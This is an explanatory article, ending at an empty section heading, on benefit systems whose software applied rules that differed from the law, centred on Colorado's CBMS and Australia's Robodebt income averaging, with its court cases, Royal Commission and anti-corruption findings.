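# Automated public benefit systems that changed the rules they were meant to apply

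## How a benefit law becomes a computer decision

Governments pay benefits to people who meet conditions set by law, such as having a low income or a disability. Large agencies decide millions of claims for these benefits, and have used computers to help since the 1960s and 1970s. At first the computers stored records and printed letters. Today they often apply the rules as well. An official or the claimant types in facts, and the software produces a decision, an amount, or a demand for repayment.

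An automated benefit system involves two sets of rules. The legal test is what the statute or regulation requires before an agency may pay someone, refuse them or charge them a debt. The coded rule is the test the software actually applies. In several countries the two differed for years. For example, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a yearly average in place of fortnightly income, and the Dutch authorities demanded full repayment of childcare benefit for small errors.

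Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that understaffed American state agencies are now experimenting with AI in this work. One agency has claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Knowing how eligibility rules usually get into a computer helps in judging such a claim.

### From the statute to the letter

One example is food stamps (now known as SNAP), a US federal food assistance programme run by the states. A household's benefit depends on its income after certain expenses, including telephone charges. If a household has $1,200 a month and a $40 phone bill, the agency should count $1,160, ignoring all other deductions.

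Congress writes the statute, which sets the broad method, and courts can later settle what it means. The Department of Agriculture fills in the detail by regulation, including the rule on telephone charges. American agencies ordinarily have to publish a draft regulation and consider public comments, so someone may object to a mistake at this stage.

State officials then write a policy manual, the agency's internal guidance on applying the law. It might explain what to do when two households share a phone. This stage has fewer checks than the earlier ones. Federal law exempts guidance that only interprets existing rules from the public comment procedure, and the manual's main readers are the staff who have to follow it.

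Before a computer can apply a manual, somebody has to turn it into business rules, which are if-then statements exact enough to program, such as "if the household reports a phone bill, subtract it from income." *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for law, describes the usual division of labour. The agency's lawyers spell out their interpretations in a detailed specification written in ordinary language, and programmers turn the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. Interviews inside a large French agency showed that this division is artificial, which suggests that programmers settle some legal questions too.

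The finished program usually stores the business rules in a rules base, or set of decision tables, and a rules engine applies them to each case. If nobody listed phone bills in the tables, the engine counts $1,200 for this household and calculates too little in food stamps. Testers can catch the error if one of them thinks to try a household with a phone bill and knows the correct result.

The decision and the letter come last. In many systems a caseworker can review the result before the agency sends it. After that, only the household can catch a mistake, and to do so it would have to know that phone charges count.

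Colorado's benefits system failed to count phone bills as an expense until programmers corrected the rule in April 2005, as the law professor Danielle Keats Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008).

### The legal terms

A person who meets the legal test is entitled to the benefit, so the agency must pay whether or not an official thinks the person deserves it. American courts treat such an entitlement as a form of property, which the state cannot take away without due process.

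An overpayment is money paid beyond what a recipient is entitled to, and the agency may reclaim it as a debt. It can happen without dishonesty. Less than 1% of food stamp benefits go to ineligible households, according to federal figures in PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, and most overpayments to those households result from mistakes by recipients, state workers or programmers.

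The burden of proof determines who loses when a disputed fact stays unclear. Applicants normally have to show that they qualify, while an agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. An automated process can in practice shift the agency's burden to the claimant by announcing a debt and leaving the claimant to disprove it.

Discretion is a decision-maker's legal power to weigh individual circumstances. In Florida, for instance, caseworkers interviewed people by telephone to decide whether "hardship" justified extending their cash assistance past the state's time limit, then typed their decision into the computer.

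Notice means that the agency tells people what it intends to do and why, early and clearly enough for them to respond. An appeal lets someone else review the decision. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American courts have required some agencies to hold a hearing, with evidence, cross-examination and an impartial decision-maker, before they cut off a benefit. But the hearing does little good without notice, because people can't dispute a reason they haven't been given.

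### What counts as changing a rule

The law, the specification and the code can each differ from the others. In a plain bug, the code doesn't match the specification, as when officials asked for phone bills to count and a programmer left them out by mistake. In other cases the code follows the specification exactly, but the specification contains a condition that the law does not allow. The household loses the same money either way, but testing the code against its specification can reveal only the first kind of error.

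When a law is unclear, several readings may be open until a court picks one. A designer who codes a defensible reading has not broken the law, but someone has still made a choice that affects everyone whose case depends on it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, give a Dutch example. The designers of the student grant system based their algorithm for travel expenses on an interpretation of the scheme that an administrative court did not accept.

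A reasonable working test is whether the software would give any person, real or hypothetical, a result that no acceptable reading of the law would give. If so, the coded rule has changed the law for that person, regardless of what anyone intended.

A program can change a benefit law by leaving out part of it, even if everything it includes is correct. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron saw an obvious temptation for programmers to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. In Florida in 2005, the online application had no menu option for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf. State law allowed such applications, but the online form was the only way to apply and caseworkers could not override it. A correct rule can also become wrong if it isn't updated. Colorado's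 programmers were late in entering cost-of-living adjustments, so the system applied the old figures until they did.

### Colorado's system and Citron's argument

The Colorado Benefits Management System, or CBMS, went live in September 2004 after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. It handled food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the US health coverage programme for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into the decision tables, and a private contractor, EDS, built the rules engine. EDS did not test the system for mistakes in the policy.

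Citron counted more than nine hundred incorrect rules that programmers had put into CBMS by April 2007. One imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer, though neither federal nor state law authorised them. Others denied Medicaid to pregnant women, or stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some rules wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

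The count comes from the state's release notes, which list corrections to the decision tables. It therefore includes only incorrect rules that someone had found and fixed by April 2007, and it probably mixes typing errors with misreadings of the law. Other figures also suggest that errors were common. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. A 2006 state audit found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases.

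A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not fix the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers typed in fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. One family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

Colorado was a bad case, but other states had problems too. A 2007 audit of the Texas system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. A class action in California alleged that the system there had cancelled Medicaid for more than five thousand people because they had not completed an annual redetermination, a check that a person still qualifies. Neither federal nor state law required one for that group.

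In all three states, caseworkers reviewed the computer's results before they became final, but their review helped little. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the well-documented habit of accepting a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. People accept the answer even when they suspect a malfunction.

Citron's legal argument starts from an old distinction in American law. A person gets an individual hearing when an agency acts against them because of their own circumstances. When an agency makes a rule for many people, individual hearings are impractical, so the public takes part in the rulemaking instead. Software like CBMS decides individual cases, but where its code departs from established policy, it also applies a new rule to thousands of people. Those people had no chance to comment on the rule because no one knew it existed. Programmers were making policy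 without the authority to do so, and mostly without realising it.

One of Citron's examples is a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but CBMS classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, or a coded rule may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The cause could also be a question that caseworkers actually saw in CBMS, whether the applicant was a "beggar", a term that appears nowhere in food stamp policy. She cannot find out which it was because CBMS kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step.

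A claimant is also unlikely to learn from a hearing that the code applies the wrong rule. Courts decide how much procedure to grant by weighing the person's stake and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's costs. Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert who can analyze the code costs $20,000 and the wrong rule takes $500 from each of a thousand people. The expert is plainly worth hiring, since $500,000 is at stake in total. But in a hearing for one claimant, the court would weigh the full $20,000 against that person's $500 and deny the request, as it would for each of the other 999.

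The law requires no public comment for interpretation, so an agency might argue that its coding is only that. I think this argument works when the code follows a defensible reading of the statute, but an income limit with no basis in any statute is not an interpretation.

A better objection is that frontline officials were bending the rules long before computers arrived, as Citron accepts. But a coded rule applies to everyone in the state, not just one caseworker's clients. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, attributes the wrong rules of this period more often to mistake or inattention than to intent.

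### From caseworkers to system designers

Six years before Citron's article, Bovens and Zouridis described how programmers came to hold this power. Their main case is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once had enormous leeway. These officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. On occasion, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

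Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, fewer clerks were needed because students began entering their own data. Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the final one a system-level bureaucracy, in which the key staff are those who design and connect the systems.

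In such an agency, discretion moves from the officials who deal with claimants to the system's designers, who choose the definitions, give vague terms a fixed meaning and decide which databases to link. Judges and supervisors had spent a century learning to control those officials, and few of their controls apply to designers. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review how agencies translate law into software, and agencies to publish their decision trees online. They also wanted hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the algorithm does not cover.

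They did not think the old system was better. Software is not influenced by whether someone arrives by car, and Dutch research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily, which fits what happened in Colorado. The gain also depends on the rules in the system being right.

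### The same law, coded fifteen times

Two studies from the University of Michigan bear on how often people get such rules right. In the earlier one, *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) audited a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they are likely to qualify for five benefits. They generated realistic households from census data and used a script to enter each one into the site. They then compared the site's answers with those from their own code, which they wrote from statutes and policy manuals. The site rejected every test household for subsidised child care, though at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. For every benefit they tested, the site failed to implement some provisions correctly.

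The comparison depends on how accurately the researchers coded the rules themselves, so they used only clear-cut rules with a single interpretation. The site's advice was unofficial, so its errors cost people money only if they believed the advice and did not apply.

An audit can show that a rule is wrong but not how it went wrong, so Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched people do the coding. They gave fifteen teams the same short extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to write a program telling members of the public how the extract applied to them. Five teams had one programmer, four had two, and six had a programmer and an upper-level law student. Teams had up to five hours and could use the internet.

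The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debts would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each type of debt needs separate treatment, so a correct program must advise a person with two types about both. Courts disagree about how to judge undue hardship. Most apply a strict standard that requires the debtor to prove three things, including that they cannot maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Others weigh all the circumstances.

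Two of the fifteen programs handled the undisputed part correctly, one written by a pair of programmers and the other by a team with a law student. Several teams read the extract as letting a fraudster escape repayment by taking out a student loan. Other teams' programs stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never heard about possible relief from student loans.

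The law students mostly understood the provision, but the outlines and flowcharts they wrote for their programming partners left out what to do about people with several debts, and the partners coded from those outlines. When one law student pointed out a fault in the program, the programmer replied that any problem lay in the written questions, and the team made no change. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned roughly how the code worked and kept returning to the meaning of the law.

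None of the nine programmer-only teams recognised "undue hardship" as an ambiguous term. Six left the user to interpret the phrase, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception. All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of the mixed teams made the test stricter than the courts do, because a strict test is easier to code. For instance, many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

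One success in six against one in nine is too few to show much about whether adding a lawyer helps. The thirteen failures on settled law are harder to dismiss, though the participants were students and recent graduates who spent an afternoon on bankruptcy law, not benefits law. Escher and colleagues warn against extending the results to firms with large budgets and long timelines. But Colorado had a professional contractor and a far larger project, and its system still contained hundreds of wrong rules.

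The teams did not notice their errors. When asked afterwards, fifteen of the nineteen programmers but none of the six law students said that court clerks without legal training could use the programs to decide real cases, with the output as the official outcome.

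## Australia's Robodebt: a yearly average in place of fortnightly income

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that used tax records to look for people the government had overpaid in benefits. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 until November 2019 through Centrelink, its benefits service. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy and law. Services Australia, which succeeded Human Services, lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme, but the central calculation stayed the same.

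Colorado's programmers made hundreds of separate mistakes. Robodebt had one central error, and it lay in the design that officials had asked for.

### The legal test and the coded rule

Centrelink pays most income support fortnightly. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount depends on the person's actual income in that fortnight. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), the aim is to support people when they need it. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight should get help then, even if they earned well earlier in the year.

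The tax office held the total that each employer had paid a person, not fortnightly figures, and the employment dates could be as vague as the whole financial year. The coded rule, called income averaging, divided this total equally among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year (13 fortnights) and claims no benefit. The student then stops work to study, and for the other 13 fortnights claims benefit and earns nothing. In this simplified example, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

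| | Legal test | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$15,600 ÷ 26 = A$600 |
| Benefit to take back per fortnight | A$0 | (A$600 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$250 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,250 |

The whole A$3,250 is false. The calculation has moved half of the student's wages into a period when there were none.

Averaging would have given the right answer if the student had earned A$600 in every fortnight of the year, but few people on benefits have such steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data in an expert report for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among people with earnings, income was stable over the financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting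 payments. Most of the others had large swings in income. More than 80% had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

These percentages show that steady income was a bad default assumption, although they do not measure how many debts were wrong. Averaging can come close to the right answer for someone whose pay varies only a little, and some recipients had under-reported their earnings. The assumption also worked against the government's own policy. Whiteford counted more than twenty changes to the law since 1980 that encouraged people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, the kind of work that averaging handles badly.

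### From the data match to the debt collector

The department first obtained people's yearly earnings from the tax office, and software compared them with what each person had declared to Centrelink. In the version that started in 2017, the software multiplied the year's earnings by the share of the year that the person had spent on benefit. The student above earned A$15,600 and spent half the year on benefit, so the software would calculate earnings of A$7,800 for that period. Because the student had correctly declared zero, it would flag a possible overpayment.

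The department then wrote to the person at the postal address or online account it had on file. The benefits dated from years earlier, so many people had moved or stopped checking the account. The letters contained phrases such as "You need to tell us", although the department had not used any of its legal powers to demand information. Officials left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

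The website showed recipients the employer's name, the amount earned and the dates, and let them confirm or correct these details. Some confirmed the figures because they had earned that much over the year. Nobody warned them that the software would spread the money evenly over the period and calculate a debt.

The system also used averaged income when a person never replied, treating silence as agreement. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to decide most cases once the online system began in September 2016. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to departmental figures that the Royal Commission published.

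The department could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. If people were still on benefits, the department deducted the debt from their current payments. Former recipients had to arrange repayment, and if they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors or seize their tax refunds. Many people first heard of their debt from a collector.

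The online system also had bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. The department had not tested the screens with users before launch. Fixing these problems would have made the system easier to use, but it would still have wrongly used a yearly average in place of fortnightly income.

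### A debt of A$1.48

Deanna Amato brought the test case that ended the scheme's use of averaging. In the *Statement of Agreed Facts* (Federal Court of Australia, 2019), her lawyers and the government's lawyers set out what had happened.

Amato worked for a café company in the 2011–12 financial year. She began studying full-time in February 2012 and then claimed Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older. Her employer reported earnings of A$24,811 for the year. The department divided this by 366 days, since 2012 was a leap year, and multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. It used that figure instead of the income she had reported for each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012, and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28.

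By the time the department looked at Amato's case, it had brought staff back into the process. Its policy manual now required compliance officers to check a person's file and try to phone them twice before raising a debt. An officer left her a message on the morning of 27 February 2018 and another the next morning, and raised the debt less than an hour after the second. All the letters had gone to an address she had left in 2014.

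This review did little to protect Amato, because the manual required the officer to apply the same rule as the software. It also barred officers from relying on the income a person had reported at the time, unless they verified it in a conversation with that person. Amato's fortnightly reports were on file, but the officer could not use them without speaking to her.

The department took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87 in September 2018. She found out in January 2019, when her accountant told her.

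Amato sued in June 2019. The following month, the department used its legal powers to demand records from her employer and her bank. The employer replied within a week and the bank within two. Using her actual fortnightly income, the department found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$482.83 and A$3.81 in two others. On these figures, the government had owed Amato about A$485.

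### Who had to prove what

Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from more than five years earlier. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

The department could have compelled employers and banks to hand over the records, as it eventually did in Amato's case. Instead, it left individuals to find them, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also points out.

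The evidence for the penalty was even weaker. The department could lawfully charge it only after establishing that the person had broken a duty to report a change in income. Officials assumed from the average that the person owed a debt, then assumed from the debt that the person had broken this duty.

Before Robodebt, the department also matched its records against tax data, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

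For Robodebt, officials proposed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about fourteen times as many as staff would have checked over that period. They could do so only by cutting most of the staff time spent on each case. The savings estimate was doubtful because officers had probably already found most of the recoverable money in the 20,000 files they checked each year.

### The claim that nothing had changed

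When critics attacked the scheme, ministers and officials replied that averaging was long-standing practice. In 2017 the head of Social Services told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that Human Services had not changed how it assessed income from tax data.

This is partly true. The department had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. When it did, staff also had other information that made the average a reasonable guide.

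The Royal Commission identified five changes under Robodebt. The department raised debts from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. It left recipients to disprove the debts, applied averaging automatically when they did not, and tried to run the whole process online without staff. It also reviewed several past years at once. Averaging, previously an occasional estimate made with the recipient's agreement, became the default for hundreds of thousands of people.

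Even an unbroken practice would not have settled the matter, since a department can't amend a statute by ignoring it for long enough.

Officials also argued that they used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to provide better information. But many people never received the letters asking for it, so the process was less fair than this suggests. The argument also fails legally, because a person's silence is not evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight.

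### Why it lasted from 2015 to 2019

The government received warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that benefit formulas depended on actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might therefore be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a briefing that recorded the department's view that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes.

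By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and the legal risk. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer involved averaging. The number of planned reviews was still 866,857, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. An accurate proposal would have been much harder to get through, because Parliament would have had to rewrite the conditions on which people had received their benefits years earlier.

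The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in late 2016, and within months newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that December to explain what was wrong with averaging. In January 2017 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry.

Social Services gave the Ombudsman new legal advice, in which one of its own lawyers approved averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. It did not at first hand over the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials said Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

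In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical problems but concluded that the business rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services had contributed heavily to the report. Ministers and officials then cited the report to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but officials persuaded the office to leave the issue out of its next report.

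People who challenged their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average, on its own, could not prove what someone had earned. LSJ reports that one member explicitly ruled the method unlawful on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report came out.

Human Services disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal. Under the departments' own arrangements, it should have referred them to Social Services, which could then consider an appeal. Instead, it recalculated the debt of the person who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. Citron worried that claimants would rarely be able to expose a wrong rule in individual hearings, but Human Services kept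 using this rule after claimants had exposed it.

In 2018 a tribunal member ruled against averaging, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. The article helped prompt the Department of Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. That August, the firm advised in a draft that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine entitlement. Officials did not act on the draft or ask for a final version.

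The department responded similarly to its first Federal Court challenge, brought by a recipient named Masterton. In March 2019 government lawyers advised it that averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero instead of defending the method and obtaining a ruling. It hoped the case would end there, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not support a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported.

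### Amato and the first class action

The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019. According to the Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the government accepted that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful. On 19 November, shortly before the court made its orders, the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone.

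Katherine Prygodicz and others started a class action on the same day, seeking the return of the money and damages for negligence. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the money, and the government soon announced refunds. It settled the remaining claims that November, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the settlement, worth about A$112 million, in June 2021.

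Because the government gave way both times, no judge decided the legality of averaging after a contested trial. The court did make a declaration in the class action, with the government's consent. It covers people whose benefit depended on fortnightly income and whose reported income the department had replaced with a higher, averaged figure. The department's decision that such a person owed a debt was invalid if it relied only on tax data and had neither evidence that the person's earnings were steady nor other support for the figure. The declaration does not rule out averaging where such evidence exists.

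In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He said senior officials and ministers should have seen that people with irregular work would get false debts. But he found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

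### Debts, money and people

Reports on Robodebt often mix up several totals. The main figures are these:

| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Discrepancies that officials planned to review in 2015 | 866,857 |
| People against whom the government unlawfully asserted debts | about 433,000 |
| Total value of those debts | at least A$1.763 billion |
| People from whom it recovered money | about 381,000 |
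| Money recovered | about A$751 million |

The first figure comes from the Royal Commission and the others from Murphy. Together, the figures imply that about 52,000 people faced an unlawful demand but paid nothing, and that the government never collected about A$1 billion of what it claimed. The government later refunded the money it had taken, which the Royal Commission put at A$746 million, and cancelled the unpaid debts.

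Other counts of the people affected are higher. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, gives about 450,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Murphy's figure is better for debts because it is clearly defined and based on evidence in the case, but it does not include everyone who received a letter and spent weeks looking for payslips.

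Garbutt-Young also puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the asserted debts and the two class action settlements. If the figure was calculated this way, it includes about A$1 billion that the government unlawfully demanded but never received.

The debts, which totalled A$1.763 billion, were unlawful because the department had not proved them. Some people had probably received more than they were entitled to, but the government cancelled their debts too, and nobody knows how much overpayment a proper check would have found.

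### The Royal Commission and the second settlement

The government elected in 2022 set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Its head, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. The Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and described dishonesty and collusion to conceal its lack of legal basis. These conclusions went well beyond Murphy's view two years earlier, which rested on much less evidence about what officials knew.

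The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which address how the scheme was able to continue. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also called for a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, publication of important tribunal rulings on benefits, and regulation of automated decisions.

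In 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement, arguing that their lawyers had not seen documents that later emerged. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Rowland described this in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. With legal and administrative costs, the total could reach A$548.5 million.

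In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court set aside the old settlement orders and approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. The judge, Beach, also let the applicants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government settled without admitting liability, so the court did not try this claim. But Beach wrote that the scheme's lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not already in March 2015.

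About 125,000 people registered for a share of the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid a debt raised by averaging, in addition to their earlier refunds. People with larger losses could ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also adds people with a psychiatric illness following the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. Two women whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices addressed the court.

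Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The company that funded the litigation sought A$71.25 million from the compensation, and Beach allowed it A$35 million. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company had appealed.

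### The anti-corruption findings

Holmes had placed some findings about individuals in a sealed chapter and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal body. The commission began investigating in April 2025, almost two years after the referral, and published its findings in March 2026. A deputy commissioner took charge because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

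The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers at Social Services as they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, an official at Social Services.

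The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used for findings of corrupt conduct. Key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the commission judged that the remaining evidence against Withnell and Wilson was not strong enough.

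That may be correct law, but the outcome is open to criticism. The investigation obtained admissions that prosecutors cannot use, and it heard witnesses in private, so the public could not watch officials answer for their decisions as it had at the Royal Commission. The decision on Halbert is also hard to reconcile with the sealed chapter, in which Holmes found that Halbert knowingly engaged in conduct that misled the Ombudsman or was intended to. The anti-corruption body had to apply a statutory definition of corrupt conduct and Holmes did not, but the two inquiries still reached very different conclusions about the same events.

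The government accepted the findings. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek promised to release the sealed chapter. The government has since released it, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

In clearing four people, the anti-corruption body decided only that their conduct in certain events of 2015, 2017 and 2018 was not corrupt. It did not examine whether ministers and department heads ran the scheme competently. Beach commented on that three months later, calling Robodebt a fiasco and an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility".

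## Two later Australian failures: divided wages and automatic cancellations

In February 2023, during the Robodebt Royal Commission, Services Australia told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about another unlawful calculation, which was older than Robodebt and affected far more debts. In July 2024, the employment department stopped cancelling some job-seekers' payments because its software had been leaving out a decision that the law required. Officials knew from the beginning that Robodebt had a legal problem, but they seem not to have noticed the problems in these two cases.

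### How Centrelink divided wages

Until 7 December 2020, people on Centrelink benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight. Under the law, income counted in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. But many employers paid on a different cycle, so a payslip could cover the end of one Centrelink fortnight and the start of the next. Some payslips gave a total without showing which days the person had worked.

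Staff could have asked the worker or the employer for the dates, but they commonly divided the total evenly among the days the payslip covered, which put some of the money in each Centrelink fortnight. The agency calls this income apportionment. The Ombudsman's *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) found that the law did not allow it. From 2003 the Social Security Act required Centrelink to spread income evenly over the 14 days of the fortnight it belonged to. Centrelink could spread it over several fortnights only for people with regular hours and pay.

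Anderson's example covers 28 days, or two Centrelink fortnights. A casual worker has a payslip for days 8 to 21 showing A$1,400. The worker earned A$1,120 of this in the first Centrelink fortnight and A$280 in the second, but the payslip doesn't show this split. Apportionment divides A$1,400 by 14 to get A$100 a day, then counts seven days' worth in each fortnight. Suppose the full benefit is A$450 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

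| | Legal test | Apportionment |
|---|---|---|
| Income, days 1–14 | A$1,120 | A$700 |
| Income, days 15–28 | A$280 | A$700 |
| Benefit, days 1–14 | A$0 | A$150 |
| Benefit, days 15–28 | A$360 | A$150 |
| Total benefit | A$360 | A$300 |

If Centrelink had paid the correct A$360, a later review that used apportionment would find an overpayment of A$60.

The wages add up to A$1,400 in both columns. The A$60 appears because this benefit runs out at A$1,000 of earnings, so the last A$120 the worker earned in the first fortnight did not reduce it. Apportionment moves that A$120 into a fortnight where it does. In *Miscalculation*, a Parliamentary Library briefing, Klapdor worked a similar example with the actual March 2020 rates and got an overpayment of A$62.70.

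The method could also favour the worker. Suppose the payslip showed A$400, all earned in the first fortnight. The legal test would give a total benefit of A$750, but apportionment would give A$800 because it would apply the A$100 allowance in both fortnights instead of one.

Robodebt averaged a whole year's earnings from tax records, whereas apportionment used a payslip that typically covered between a week and a month. Apportionment could therefore move wages into the wrong fortnight but not into the wrong half of the year. It was less automated, since staff applied it when they calculated or reviewed someone's payments, but they did so routinely enough that it worked much like a coded rule.

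The two problems overlap. The Robodebt refunds were for debts based on averaged tax data, but officials based some debts in the Robodebt programmes on payslips or bank statements. Klapdor thinks staff probably calculated many of the payslip debts by apportionment.

### Thirty years of debts

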